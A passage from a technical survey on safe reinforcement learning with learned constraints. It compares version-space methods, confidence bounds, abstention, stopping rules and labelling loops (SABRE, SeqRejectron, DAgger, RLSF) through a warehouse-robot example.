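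Because the thresholds are tested in order, each test can use the full $\delta$ instead of a share of it. The procedure can certify a threshold that violates the requirement only if it wrongly passes the first such threshold in the order, which happens with probability at most $\delta$. The developer has to fix the order before drawing the labels.

The resulting policies met the cost budget on twelve of fifteen simulated robot tasks. Policies that imitated only runs known to be within budget met it on as many, but that method requires a label on every run. The procedure issued a certificate on only four tasks, and the other eight successes came from fallback selections that had no certificate.

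The limited number of labels explains some of the refusals. Only about 30 of the 200 labelled runs fall in the top 15%, and at most four of them can be over budget if the developer is to certify a share of 0.25. Certifying a share of 0.02 would take about 114 labelled runs in the selection, none over budget, which requires about 760 labels in total. On several tasks, though, every selection had too large a share of runs over budget. When Haroon and Fleming varied the requirement, they could certify no task at 0.05 and almost none at 0.10.

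A certificate is also less trustworthy on a task where the procedure rarely issues one. In repeated draws of the 200 labels, the procedure certified bad selections less than 10% of the time on every task, as the theorem requires. But on a task with a four-legged robot, it issued a certificate in fewer than 1% of draws, and all of those certificates were wrong.

Even a correct certificate covers only the training set, not the policy trained on it. On a swimming task, only 14.5% of the selected runs were over budget, well within the requirement, yet the policy that imitated them had an average cost of 59 against a budget of 20. A policy trained only on runs within budget also exceeded the budget, with a cost of 37. Imitation errors can take the robot into states that the selected runs never visited.

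Haroon and Fleming therefore test the finished policies separately by running them and recording their costs. Across all fifteen tasks, they estimate a 0.224 probability that a run exceeds its budget, compared with 0.627 for policies that imitate the whole log. An empirical Bernstein bound on average cost certified ten of the tasks in every repetition, while twelve met the budget on average.

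## Confining the policy to states where the constraint is known

The bounds and tests described so far apply to a policy after training, and they often fail to certify a safe one. A developer can instead restrict the policy during training, so that it takes an action only if every constraint that fits the labels permits it. Safety then doesn't depend on a density ratio. The policy loses reward by avoiding actions that the labels don't show to be safe, but it doesn't violate the constraint.

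### Every constraint that fits the labels

The developer first chooses a class $\mathcal{F}$ of candidate constraints, such as all straight-line boundaries in a space of image features. Each candidate $f$ assigns 1 to unsafe state-action pairs and 0 to safe ones, as the true cost does. Given a set $D$ of labelled pairs, the version space is the set of candidates that match every label:

$$\mathcal{F}_D=\{f\in\mathcal{F}:\ f(s,a)=c(s,a)\ \text{for every}\ (s,a)\in D\}.$$

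The region of disagreement consists of the states in which two members of the version space give different answers for some action.

The safety argument requires realizability, the assumption that the true cost $c$ is in $\mathcal{F}$. Correct labels never eliminate $c$ from the version space, so any action that all members classify as safe is safe. If the cost classifier flags a pair whenever at least one member does, its only errors are false alarms. Its missed-hazard rate $M(\pi)$ is therefore zero for every policy, however far the policy moves from the training data, and $V(\pi)\le\hat V(\pi)$.

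A warehouse robot can see a patch of floor before driving onto it, so let the state be the patch ahead and the risky action be to drive on. Suppose $\mathcal{F}$ contains all 16 ways to classify the four kinds of state, and people have labelled open floor and visible spills but neither wrap nor the loading dock. Four candidates fit these labels, and they disagree about wrap and the dock. Policies One and Two each put the robot in these two states 0.101 of the time, so the developer would have to reject both. The robot may drive only on open floor. A single label for the dock would allow it to drive there too, while a single label for wrap would permanently rule out driving on wrap.

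### SABRE

Two labels are enough in the warehouse, but someone has to find the states that need them. *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) presents SABRE, an algorithm that searches for such states without taking any unsafe action. It needs a policy already known to be safe everywhere, such as standing still, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm that can optimise any reward over a given set of policies. People provide labels between episodes, and only for states the agent has observed.

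1. Fix the set of policies that take only actions all members of the version space classify as safe, and include the known safe policy.
2. Replace the task reward with an exploration reward, which is 1 in the region of disagreement and 0 elsewhere.
3. Find the policy in the fixed set that earns the most exploration reward, and run it for $m$ episodes. It reaches disputed states but does not take disputed actions.
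4. Have people label the disputed actions in those states, and drop every candidate that contradicts a label.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several times, then return to step 1, where the smaller version space permits more policies.
6. After enough rounds, optimise the task reward over the permitted policies.

A robot may have to cross newly cleared floor before it can see what lies beyond, so each return to step 1 extends its knowledge by roughly one time step. The theory therefore uses as many rounds as an episode has time steps.

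A lemma limits the reward that the agent loses by keeping to permitted actions. Let $H$ be the number of steps in an episode, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Let $U(D)$ be the highest probability, over all truly safe policies, of meeting the region of disagreement during an episode. The best permitted policy then earns at most

$$H\,U(D)$$

less than the best safe policy. To prove this, take the best safe policy and switch to the known safe policy whenever it meets a disputed state. The result is a permitted policy. It behaves differently only in episodes that meet the region of disagreement, which happen with probability at most $U(D)$, and it can lose no more than $H$ in each. With $H=100$ and $U(D)=0.01$, the loss is at most 1 out of a possible 100.

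A simpler method would optimise the task reward from the start and ask for a label whenever the agent met a disputed state. It would be just as safe, but Bennett and colleagues could not show how fast $U(D)$ falls or how many labels it needs, because nothing would drive the agent towards the remaining disputed states and the distribution of states it visits could change every episode.

### How many episodes and labels

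Two quantities determine how long SABRE takes. The policy-cover dimension $d_\Pi$ describes how many policies it takes to cover the environment. For any set of safe policies, there must be $d_\Pi$ policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_{d_\Pi}$ such that every policy $\pi$ in the set satisfies

$$d^\pi(X)\;\le\;\sum_{i=1}^{d_\Pi}d^{\pi_i}(X)\qquad\text{for every set of states }X,$$

where $d^\pi(X)$ is the average share of an episode spent in $X$. With finitely many states, $d_\Pi$ is at most the number of states, because one can choose, for each state, the policy that visits it most. An equal mixture of the covering policies has a density ratio of at most $d_\Pi$ for every policy in the set. SABRE therefore depends on a kind of concentrability coefficient after all, but only for its reward guarantee.

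The disagreement coefficient $d_\theta$ describes how quickly disagreement among the candidates shrinks as they get closer to the true constraint. Take all candidates that differ from the true constraint on at most a share $r$ of visits, and find the share of visits on which at least two of them disagree. The coefficient is the largest value, over $r$, of that second share divided by $r$. If floor becomes unsafe above some level of gloss, and gloss is uniformly distributed, candidates within $r$ of the truth disagree on at most $2r$ of visits, so the coefficient is 2. The coefficient is much larger if the hazard could be anywhere. Suppose at most one of 1,000 equally visited aisles is unsafe, and in fact none is. Each candidate is then wrong on at most 0.001 of visits, but every aisle is one on which some candidates disagree, so the coefficient is 1,000.

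To come within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy's reward, SABRE needs on the order of

$$\frac{H^4 d_\Pi d_\theta^2 d_{\mathrm{VC}}}{\varepsilon}+H d_\Pi\, n_{\mathrm{RL}}\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{H^2}\right)\ \text{episodes}\qquad\text{and}\qquad A H^2 d_\Pi d_\theta^2 d_{\mathrm{VC}}\log\frac1\varepsilon\ \text{labels},$$

up to constants and other logarithms. Here $A$ is the number of actions, $n_{\mathrm{RL}}$ is the number of episodes that the underlying learning algorithm needs for a given accuracy, and $d_{\mathrm{VC}}$ is the VC dimension of $\mathcal{F}$, the largest number of pairs that its members can classify in every possible way. When $\varepsilon$ falls from 0.1 to 0.001, the first term for episodes grows a hundredfold but the number of labels only triples. The reward guarantee holds with high probability, whereas the safety guarantee is certain as long as $\mathcal{F}$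 contains the true constraint.

Bennett and colleagues tested SABRE in a small simulated environment with five-step episodes, four actions and 21 hidden states. One path gives high reward but reveals the constraint more slowly than a second, low-reward path. Over 7,000 episodes in each of five runs, SABRE took no unsafe actions and requested labels for about 0.2% of the state-action pairs it encountered. It first earned negative reward on the low-reward path, then found a nearly optimal policy. A standard algorithm without safety restrictions reached a similar reward more directly but took many unsafe actions.

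The experiment shows that the method can work with far fewer episodes than the theory requires. For this type of environment and the learning algorithm in the theorem's example, the required number grows as $H^9S^9A^4/\varepsilon^2$, where $S$ is the number of hidden states. Even with every other factor set to 1, this is about $4\times10^{20}$ episodes for $\varepsilon$ near 1. The experiment used a more practical learning algorithm that has no such guarantee. It also used a constraint that was linear in the features given to the agent, so realizability held by construction.

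Linearity also made the region of disagreement easy to compute. For each new pair, the algorithm finds the highest and lowest safety scores that any linear rule consistent with the labels can give it. If the two scores have different signs, the pair is in the region of disagreement. Each search is a linear programme, which standard software solves quickly. No comparable exact test is practical for large neural networks.

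### Numerical confidence widths

Yes-or-no labels can leave a wide gap between known safe and known unsafe states. If a floor with a gloss of 0.2 is safe and one with a gloss of 0.8 is unsafe, the safety threshold could be anywhere in between. If the robot could instead measure how slippery each surface is, and slipperiness rose linearly with gloss, two accurate measurements would locate the threshold. With numerical feedback, a developer can replace the version space with a confidence interval around an estimated cost.

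Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, do this for environments with finitely many states and actions. Their agent observes noisy costs and must also learn the transition probabilities. After $N$ visits to a pair at a given step of the episode, the algorithm uses the inflated cost

$$\text{average observed cost}+(1+H|S|)\sqrt{\frac{Z}{N}},\qquad Z=\ln\frac{16|S|^2|A|HK}{\delta},$$

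where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, $K$ is the planned number of episodes and $\delta$ the permitted probability of failure. The 1 covers errors in the cost, and $H|S|$ covers errors in the transition probabilities, which affect the cost of all later steps. The algorithm considers only policies whose inflated total cost is within the budget, and among these it chooses the one with the highest optimistic estimate of reward.

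At first the inflation is so large that no policy qualifies, so the agent follows a known policy whose expected cost $B_0$ is strictly below the budget $B$. It continues until that policy's inflated cost falls below the midpoint of $B_0$ and $B$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the policy in every episode has an expected cost within the budget. The bound on the total reward lost over $K$ episodes grows as $\sqrt K/(B-B_0)$, so it is smaller when the starting policy has a lower expected cost.

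The constants make this guarantee impractical even for four states. With $H=100$, four actions, $\delta=0.05$ and a budget of 2 violations per episode (the usual rate of 0.02 per step), suppose the known safe policy is to stand still at no cost. Its inflated cost must fall below 1 per episode, or 0.01 per step, and the robot has to stand still for about 63 billion episodes before it does.

For when no safe policy is known, Liu and colleagues give another algorithm whose total violation stays below a constant, however many episodes it runs. That total is a net sum, so episodes under the budget can offset episodes over it.

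Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto (2024), in *Long-Term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, return to yes-or-no labels but allow them to be noisy. They assume that the probability of a "safe" label is an increasing function, such as the logistic curve, of a score $\phi(s,a)\cdot w$, where $\phi$ is a known list of features and $w$ an unknown list of weights. Their model is a generalised linear model. With high probability, the true score differs from the estimated one by at most

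$$\beta\sqrt{\phi^\top W^{-1}\phi},\qquad W=\sum_j\phi_j\phi_j^\top,$$

where the sum runs over all labelled pairs and $\beta$ depends on the noise and the confidence level. The width is small for feature combinations that the labels cover well. If each of the four warehouse states had its own feature, the width would be $\beta$ divided by the square root of the number of labels for that state. With 10,000 labels from $\mu$, it would be about 31 times as large for wrap and the dock as for open floor.

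The agent may take an action only if the lower limit of its score is high enough. This isn't always sufficient, because an action can be safe now but leave no safe action later. A car travelling at 100 km/h a metre from a brick wall cannot switch to a safe policy. Wachi and colleagues therefore use a conservative policy, such as driving slowly, instead of one that is safe everywhere. The conservative policy limits how much the state changes at each step. If similar state-action pairs have similar features, this also limits how fast the score can fall. The agent keeps enough margin to cover the possible fall over the rest of the episode, and departs further from the conservative policy when it has more margin than it needs.

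The theorem's formula for the safety of a whole episode seems to contain a misprint, because the failure probability it allows approaches 1 as the individual actions become safer. The intended bound is presumably the product of the per-action safety probabilities. If each action is safe with probability at least 0.999, whatever happened before, then 50 actions in a row are all safe with probability at least $0.999^{50}$, or about 95%.

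In 100 random grid worlds with 50-step episodes, the method took no unsafe actions and earned 76% of the reward of an agent that ignored safety. An agent that checked only the safety of the current action took 3.3 unsafe actions on average and earned 86%. The constraints in these grid worlds followed the assumed model, so again the experiment did not test that assumption.

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* by Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) uses a finite set of possible models instead of an interval. The cost function is known, and the uncertainty concerns how the environment responds to actions. The method draws $M$ random models of the dynamics from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, and requires the policy to stay within a slightly reduced budget in every one of them. If at least one sampled model is close enough to the real dynamics, the policy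 is also within the full budget in reality. For this to happen with probability at least $1-\delta$, it is enough to draw

$$M\ge\frac{\ln\delta}{\ln\!\big(1-e^{-d_x(G^2/2+\varphi)}\big)}$$

models. Here $d_x$ is the number of state variables, $G$ limits how far the real dynamics are from the prior model, and $\varphi$ grows as the required closeness becomes stricter. With illustrative values of $d_x=4$, $G=2$, $\varphi=3$ and $\delta=0.05$, $M$ is about 1.5 billion. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the number can be large and find that far fewer models suffice in practice. They also replaced the Gaussian process with a set of neural networks to control a remote-controlled race car. Starting from a policy trained on recorded drives, the car improved its reward and stayed within its cost limit throughout online training, in three repetitions.

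| | What the agent must learn | What it needs in advance | Safety guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bennett and colleagues | Constraint and transitions | True constraint in the class, policy safe in every state | No unsafe action, with certainty |
| Liu and colleagues | Costs and transitions | Policy strictly within budget, and its cost | Expected cost within budget in every episode, with high probability |
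| Wachi and colleagues | Constraint and transitions | Correct features, limits on how fast they change, conservative policy | Every action in an episode safe, with high probability |
| Vignola and colleagues | Transitions | Cost function, prior model, policy safe under all plausible dynamics | Expected cost within budget in every episode, with high probability |

A developer could apply the sampling idea to an unknown constraint by training many cost classifiers on the same labels and requiring the policy to stay within budget under each one. But the sample would have to include a classifier close to the true cost. Networks trained on labels without any wrap may all classify wrap as safe, even if the version space contains candidates that don't. Agreement within the sample is therefore weaker evidence than agreement across the whole version space.

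### When the true constraint is not in the class

Bennett and colleagues call their reliance on realizability a major limitation of their work. The assumption fails in the earlier case where wrap looks exactly like open floor, because every candidate must classify the two the same way and the true constraint does not.

If nobody has labelled any wrap, all floor-looking states in the data are safe, so every member of the version space classifies them as safe and the method gives no warning. It would permit a version of Policy One that avoids the spills, with a guaranteed violation rate of zero and a true rate of 0.10.

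If the data do include a label for wrap, the same image has been labelled both safe and unsafe. No candidate fits both labels, so the version space is empty. This should alert the developer, but a literal implementation of the rule would permit every action, because when there are no candidates, it is trivially true that all of them classify an action as safe. The program has to check for an empty version space and fall back on the known safe policy.

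SABRE's sparing use of labels makes the silent failure more likely. A random sample of 5,000 labeled states from $\mu$ would have a 99.3% chance of including some wrap. But Bennett and colleagues' implementation updates the region of disagreement after each label. Once one floor-looking state has a "safe" label, no floor-looking state is in dispute, and SABRE never selects one for labeling again. The chance that the first floor-looking state it labels is wrap is only about 0.1%. A developer who uses this method should therefore also have people check random states on which all the candidates agree.

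The class can be too narrow even when the features are good enough. Suppose the candidates are all rules of the form "unsafe above some level of gloss", and wrap is duller than open floor. The camera's features distinguish the two, but once open floor is labeled "safe", every remaining candidate wrongly classifies wrap as safe too. A larger class would avoid this mistake, but its candidates would disagree more. The class of all 16 classifications contains the true one whenever the features distinguish the four states, but a label for one state then provides no information about the others.

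Wrong labels cause a similar failure, since a single one rules out the true constraint. If 1% of labels are wrong at random, the chance that 500 labels are all correct is 0.7%. A statistical model such as that of Wachi and colleagues can tolerate this kind of noise, but it still needs the right features.

### Abstaining on part of the distribution

Avoiding every disputed state can be excessive when the budget allows some violations. In the example with 1,000 aisles, suppose people have labelled 500 safe. The other 500 are still disputed, so the robot must avoid half the warehouse, even though at most one aisle can be unsafe.

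Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, analyse this trade-off for classifiers that may abstain. Since no algorithm can guarantee accuracy under an arbitrary shift without some way to refuse, they give each abstention a fixed cost $\alpha$, smaller than the cost of 1 for an error. The learner has $n$ labelled training examples and $n$ unlabelled examples $x_i$ from the new distribution. It fits a classifier $h$ and then chooses a probability $a_i$ of abstaining on each new example by solving

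$$\min_{a}\ \max_{f\in\mathcal{F}_D}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\alpha a_i+(1-a_i)\,|f(x_i)-h(x_i)|\Big].$$

The maximum is taken over every labelling the true constraint could give. In the warehouse with 1,000 aisles, never abstaining could give an average error of up to 0.001. At $\alpha=0.1$, abstaining on all 500 disputed aisles would add a penalty of 0.05, so the algorithm doesn't abstain.

If the true constraint is in the class, the expected loss is at most

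$$\alpha\,\mathrm{TV}+\frac{2d_{\mathrm{VC}}\log_2(3n)}{n}.$$

This bound is 0.022 for Policy One with the class of all 16 classifications ($d_{\mathrm{VC}}=4$), $n=10{,}000$ and $\alpha=0.1$. Missed hazards are part of the loss, so the same bound applies to their expected rate, but the budget leaves only 0.01 for them. With 100,000 examples and $\alpha=0.05$, the bound falls to 0.006. A lower $\alpha$ makes the algorithm abstain more readily, so the robot gives up more routes.

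Kalai and Kanade also prove a version that replaces total variation with the excess of the new distribution over $k$ times the old one. Siry and colleagues use the same excess in their mixed bound on missed hazards, but Kalai and Kanade use it to bound the cost of abstaining.

PQ learning, which Goldwasser and others introduced, sets separate limits for errors and abstentions. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) states the two requirements. On the new distribution, the classifier may answer wrongly with probability at most $\varepsilon$, not counting abstentions. On the training distribution, it may abstain with probability at most $\varepsilon$. By the same reasoning as in the earlier bound $M(\pi)\le m+\mathrm{TV}$, the classifier then abstains on the new distribution with probability at most $\mathrm{TV}+\varepsilon$. The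 distance between the distributions therefore limits how often the robot refuses to act, whereas in the earlier bound it limited how often the robot does harm.

The separate limits require more data. The error in PQ learning shrinks as $\sqrt{d_{\mathrm{VC}}/n}$, and no algorithm can improve on this rate. The corresponding term for Kalai and Kanade shrinks as $d_{\mathrm{VC}}/n$, ignoring logarithmic factors. With $d_{\mathrm{VC}}=4$ and $n=10{,}000$, the two expressions are 0.02 and 0.0004.

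### Rejecting the whole distribution

In testable learning with distribution shift (TDS learning), the model of Klivans and colleagues described earlier, the algorithm may refuse an entire distribution. In one of their tests, the algorithm learns the boundary between the classes accurately enough to leave only a narrow region of disagreement, then accepts the distribution if few new examples fall in that region.

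A developer can use the same check on a finished policy. If the cost classifier and the true constraint are both in the version space, they can differ only in the region of disagreement, so $M(\pi)$ is at most the share of visits that fall there. If none of 299 independent visits fall in that region, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence that the missed-hazard rate is below 0.01, without labelling any of them. For the two warehouse policies, with wrap and the dock both unlabelled, the share is 0.101. The test would reject both policies, whereas a PQ learner could abstain on the dock and wrap and let the robot continue elsewhere.

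The disagreement test works well for flat boundaries through the centre of the data. Klivans and colleagues show that for flat boundaries in general, the test can require a number of examples exponential in the dimension. The boundary may be so far out that almost all training examples have the same label, which leaves its position uncertain. They therefore combine the disagreement test with one that compares the moments of the two distributions, which are averages of powers and products of the inputs.

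Moment tests can reject a distribution that differs only slightly from the training data. Goel and colleagues instead use an algorithm that finds regions where a simple polynomial takes unusually large values on the new examples. Almost all the examples in such a region are outliers, so the algorithm removes them. This lets a TDS learner accept shifts about as large as its permitted error, and lets a PQ learner run efficiently for several standard classes. These guarantees again require training inputs from a convenient distribution, which the states in a robot's logs are unlikely to follow.

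### Stopping a run in time

A robot makes many decisions in a row, so applying a method that abstains on single examples means deciding when to interrupt a run. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) studies this problem for policies that imitate an expert when the environment's dynamics change between training and deployment. The learner has the expert's states and actions from the training environment, but only the same expert's states from the deployment environment. It must rarely stop in the training environment, and in the deployment environment its cost before stopping must be close to the expert's.

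Their algorithm, SeqRejectron, applies the version-space idea to policies.

1. Keep every policy that matches all the demonstrated actions, and choose one of them as the base policy.
2. Choose a small set of other policies from this version space, called validators.
3. Run the base policy as long as every validator would take the same action.
4. Stop at the first disagreement, before acting.

If every policy in the version space served as a validator, the run would stop before any possible mistake, but it might stop almost immediately. A few validators are enough to stop in time on most runs. If we draw $K+1$ policies at random from the same distribution over the version space, the chance that the last one disagrees with the base policy before any of the others do is at most $1/(K+1)$ on any run. The other $K$ therefore stop the run in time with probability at least $K/(K+1)$. A minimax argument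 extends this from a randomly drawn policy to every policy in the version space, including the expert. The required number of validators doesn't depend on the length of the run or the number of policies in the class.

For deterministic policies, with $m$ demonstrations and $n$ recordings, SeqRejectron's guarantee is

$$\text{stopping rate in the old environment}\le\frac{Q}{m},\qquad\text{excess cost}\le C_{\max}\left(\eta+\sqrt{\frac{2\eta Q}{n}}+\frac{3Q}{n}\right),$$

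apart from a small computational error. Here $C_{\max}$ is the largest possible cost of a run, $\eta$ is a tolerance that the developer chooses, and $Q$ is roughly the number of validators times the logarithm of the number of policies. With a million policies and 95% confidence, about 8.4 million demonstrations and as many recordings bring both the stopping rate and the excess cost, as a share of $C_{\max}$, below 0.05. If the policies choose actions at random, SeqRejectron adds up small differences between their action probabilities and stops when the total exceeds a threshold.

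The experiments used only 30 demonstrations and an approximate version space, so the theorem does not cover them. When SeqRejectron stopped, the expert took over. This closed 99.8% of the performance gap between the imitator and the expert in a pendulum task where the pendulum became 40% heavier, and SeqRejectron stopped in only 2.4% of episodes in the old environment. It closed 51% of the gap for a simulated walker with its motor torque cut to 40%. In four of the five environments, simpler voting rules and randomly chosen validators did about as well.

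The choice of candidate policies mattered more. For the walker, policies trained on resampled demonstrations closed 16% of the gap, while policies that Goel and colleagues also trained to disagree with the base policy in the new states closed 51%. In one version of an Atari game, the expert took the same action in every training state, so the resampled policies all agreed and never stopped. Cost classifiers trained on floor labels could agree about wrap for the same reason.

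A developer could adapt SeqRejectron to bound constraint violations under a newly optimised policy, though it gives no such bound as it stands. The cost classifier would be the base, and other classifiers that fit all the labels would be the validators. The robot would stop at the first pair that the base passes and a validator flags. The unlabelled runs would have to come from the optimised policy, in a simulator or a closed-off aisle. Expert recordings are enough in imitation because the imitator and the expert behave identically until they first disagree, but an optimised policy has no such expert. If the true constraint is in the classifier class, the same counting argument would then bound the share of a fixed policy's runs that reach a missed hazard before stopping.

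Goel and colleagues also have a version for experts outside the policy class, which penalises candidates that contradict the demonstrations instead of excluding them. If the best policy in the class departs from the expert in a fraction $\Delta$ of runs, the bounds on stopping and excess cost grow with $\sqrt\Delta$. The bounds are useful when $\Delta$ is tiny in both environments. If wrap looks like open floor and a tenth of the new policy's runs cross it, $\Delta$ is 0.1 and $\sqrt\Delta$ is about 0.32.

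Stopping must also be safe and practical. A car at speed can't stop in place the way a warehouse robot usually can. Even in the original setting, SeqRejectron can stop in nearly every run when the shift is large. If the developer retrains the policy to avoid these interruptions, the policy will favour states where the current validators agree, including states with hazards they all miss. The developer would then need new runs from the retrained policy and a new set of validators.

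## Labelling the states the new policy visits

A label from a state that the new policy visits is far more useful than a label from the old data, because it can be used to bound the new policy's missed-hazard rate directly, without an inequality relating the two distributions. Suppose a developer wants to show, at 95% confidence, that this rate is at most 0.01. The table gives the number of labels needed if none of them is a missed hazard. It assumes that the policy shifts as far from $\mu$ as Policies One and Two do, and that the developer knows the size of the shift exactly.

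| Source of labels | Bound | Required limit on $m$ | Clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| New policy | None needed | – | 299 |
| $\mu$ | Maximum ratio | 0.0001 | 30,000 |
| $\mu$ | Centred chi-squared | 0.000010 | 295,000 |
| $\mu$ | Cauchy–Schwarz | 0.000009 | 325,000 |
| $\mu$ | KL, by inversion | $6\times10^{-20}$ | $5\times10^{19}$ |
| $\mu$ | Total variation | Impossible | No number is enough |

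The label counts all come from the $3/n$ rule. With a maximum ratio of 100, $m$ must be below $0.01/100 = 0.0001$, which takes about $3/0.0001 = 30{,}000$ labels to confirm. The Cauchy–Schwarz bound requires $m$ to be below $0.01^2/10.84$, or about $9.2 \times 10^{-6}$. The total variation bound stays above 0.01 even for a perfect classifier, because the total variation distance alone is 0.099.

The labels from $\mu$ also have to show no wrap, but with the present classifier a sample of 30,000 would contain about 30 pieces. So no amount of old data can certify Policy Two by these bounds until the classifier improves.

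### Running a policy that nobody has certified

Someone has to run the new policy before knowing whether it is safe. Running it in a simulator is harmless, but the labels then describe simulated visits. If the simulated floor has no wrap on it, 299 clean labels are no evidence of how the policy handles wrap on a real floor.

A person can also supervise the real robot and stop it before it reaches a hazard. The test can end at the first hazard the classifier misses, so a bad policy has little time to do damage. Under Policy One, this takes ten random visits on average. Supervision works only if the supervisor recognises those hazards.

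The remaining option is to introduce the new policy in small steps. Suppose the developer knows that Policy Two's violation rate is 0.011 and assigns each run at random to Policy Two or the new policy. To keep the expected rate within 0.02 even if the new policy is always in violation, the developer can assign it at most one run in 110. Collecting one visit from each of 299 runs under the new policy would then take about 33,000 runs, though only the 299 visits would need human labels. The cap on action probabilities that Prinster and colleagues use is less wasteful because it sets the size of each step using calibration labels.

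### Deploying, labelling, retraining and re-optimising

Labels from the new policy can also improve the classifier. The usual loop has four steps.

1. Run the current policy and record the states it visits.
2. Have people label some of them, including states that the classifier passes.
3. Add these labels to all the earlier ones and retrain the classifier.
4. Optimise the policy against the new classifier, and return to step 1.

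In the warehouse, 50 random labels from Policy One have only a 0.5% chance ($0.9^{50}$) of missing the wrap. After retraining, the optimiser presumably has to give up the route past the packing stations. But suppose the next fastest route crosses a patch of clear oil in an aisle that neither the training data nor Policy One covers, so the 50 labels contain no information about it. The classifier was not trained on oil and classifies it as safe. The next policy may spend a tenth of its time there, which would make its missed-hazard rate 0.10 again.

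### What the no-regret argument covers

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) analyses a loop of this kind for programs that copy an expert. Its algorithm, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), runs the learner's current policy, has the expert label each visited state with the right action, and retrains the policy on all the labels collected so far.

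In a racing game whose track floats in space, a program trained only on the expert's laps kept falling off. Training on more laps didn't help, because the expert rarely needed to recover from a mistake. After 15 rounds of DAgger, each one lap long, the kart no longer fell off. In a second game, results were slightly better when the expert kept control for part of the time in the early rounds. A supervisor could share control of a warehouse robot in the same way.

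The theory treats the loop as a repeated game. In round $i$ the learner commits to a classifier $\hat c_i$, the optimiser responds with a policy $\pi_i$, and the labels then reveal the classifier's loss on the states that $\pi_i$ visits. Write $\ell_i(f)$ for the average loss of any classifier $f$ on those states. A learning method has no regret if

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\hat c_i)\;\le\;\min_f\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(f)+\gamma_N,\qquad \gamma_N\to0.$$

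The left side is the average loss of the classifiers used, each on the states that its own policy visited. The minimum on the right is the loss of the single classifier that would have done best over all $N$ rounds. The inequality holds however the distributions are chosen, even by an opponent who knows $\hat c_i$, so it covers an optimiser that steers the policy towards states the classifier mislabels.

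If the loss is never smaller than the classification error, the left side is also an upper bound on the average missed-hazard rate. If every policy has a predicted violation rate of at most 0.01 and the right side is 0.01, the average true violation rate over the rounds is at most 0.02. Ross and colleagues point out that at least one of the $N$ policies has a rate no higher than the average, and that the expected rate of a policy drawn at random from them equals the average.

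None of this applies to policy $N+1$, because its loss isn't in the average. The latest classifier was trained on data from every earlier round, but the next policy may visit new states. Even the rounds in the average can differ greatly. An average missed-hazard rate of 0.01 over 100 rounds could come from one round in which the robot spends all its time on missed hazards and none in the other 99.

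The argument also requires the retraining to have no regret. Retraining on all the data meets this condition if the loss is strongly convex in the classifier's parameters, but a neural network's loss isn't. The minimum on the right must also be small, which it won't be if wrap looks exactly like open floor. With finitely many runs, the theorem adds a sampling term of $\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)/(kN)}$ for losses between 0 and 1, where $k$ is the number of runs per round. Reducing this term to 0.01 at 95% confidence takes about 60,000 runs in total.

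A developer can avoid most of these conditions by freezing one policy and labelling a fresh sample of the states it visits. Fifty clean labels only show that the policy's missed-hazard rate is below 0.058, which is almost three times the whole safety budget, so the final test needs 299 clean labels. If the developer wants to test a policy in each of 20 rounds and deploy any that passes, splitting the error probability equally across the rounds raises the requirement to 597 clean labels per round.

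### Learning from safety feedback

Chirra and colleagues built this loop for constraints in a method called Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF). An evaluator watches a run in segments and marks a segment unsafe if it contains at least one unsafe state. The method then has to infer which states in that segment were unsafe.

If $p(s,a)$ is the estimated probability that a pair is safe, the probability that a whole segment is safe is the product of $p$ over its steps. Fitting this product directly fails for long segments because it collapses towards zero, and the training gradients vanish or explode. RLSF instead gives every pair the label of its segment and trains an ordinary classifier on the pairs. With enough data, the best estimate for a pair is

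$$p^*(s,a)=\frac{g(s,a)}{g(s,a)+u(s,a)},$$

where $g$ and $u$ are the frequencies with which the pair appears in safe and unsafe segments. The classifier flags a pair when $p^*$ is below one half. An unsafe pair never appears in a safe segment, so with correct labels the method always flags it if the feedback contains it. A safe pair gets a false alarm if it appears more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones.

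Segment length strongly affects which states the classifier flags. Suppose each step under Policy Two violates the constraint independently with probability 0.011. In segments longer than about 63 steps, most visits to open floor occur in a segment with a violation at another step, so the classifier flags open floor. Chirra and colleagues labelled every step separately in their driving and obstacle tasks. In the driving tasks, the untrained policy was so unsafe that an evaluator would have marked every long segment as unsafe.

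To save labels, RLSF sends a run to the evaluator only if it contains enough novel states. It multiplies each state by a fixed random matrix and keeps only the signs of the results, which gives similar states the same short code. A state is novel if its code hasn't appeared in the feedback so far. The number of queries falls automatically as the policy converges. Chirra and colleagues found that the classifier was less accurate on novel runs, which supports querying those runs. They also found that choosing runs by novelty worked better than choosing them at random or by the classifier's uncertainty.

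Querying by novelty misses two cases. Like SABRE, it doesn't query wrap that looks like open floor once the feedback contains open floor. It also doesn't query a new action in a familiar state, because the code covers only the state. Chirra and colleagues tried including the action, but performance got worse. Labels chosen for novelty aren't a random sample of visits, so the $3/n$ rule doesn't apply to them, and a final test needs separate labels.

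The table compares policies trained on the learned cost with policies trained by a standard method given the true cost. The constraints limit a simulated robot's position or speed. The evaluator gave one label per run. The learned-cost figures are averages over six training runs, while the true-cost figures come from the best run.

| Task | Violation rate, learned cost | Violation rate, known cost | Reward relative to known cost | Runs labelled |
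|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle | 1.90% | 0.40% | 80% | 890 |
| Car Circle | 0.54% | 0.84% | 65% | 1,063 |
| Blocked Swimmer | 0.01% | 3.91% | 71% | 647 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.06% | 0.42% | 76% | 4,113 |
| Hopper | 0.29% | 0.19% | 83% | 1,925 |
| Walker2d | 0.05% | 0.16% | 94% | 4,170 |

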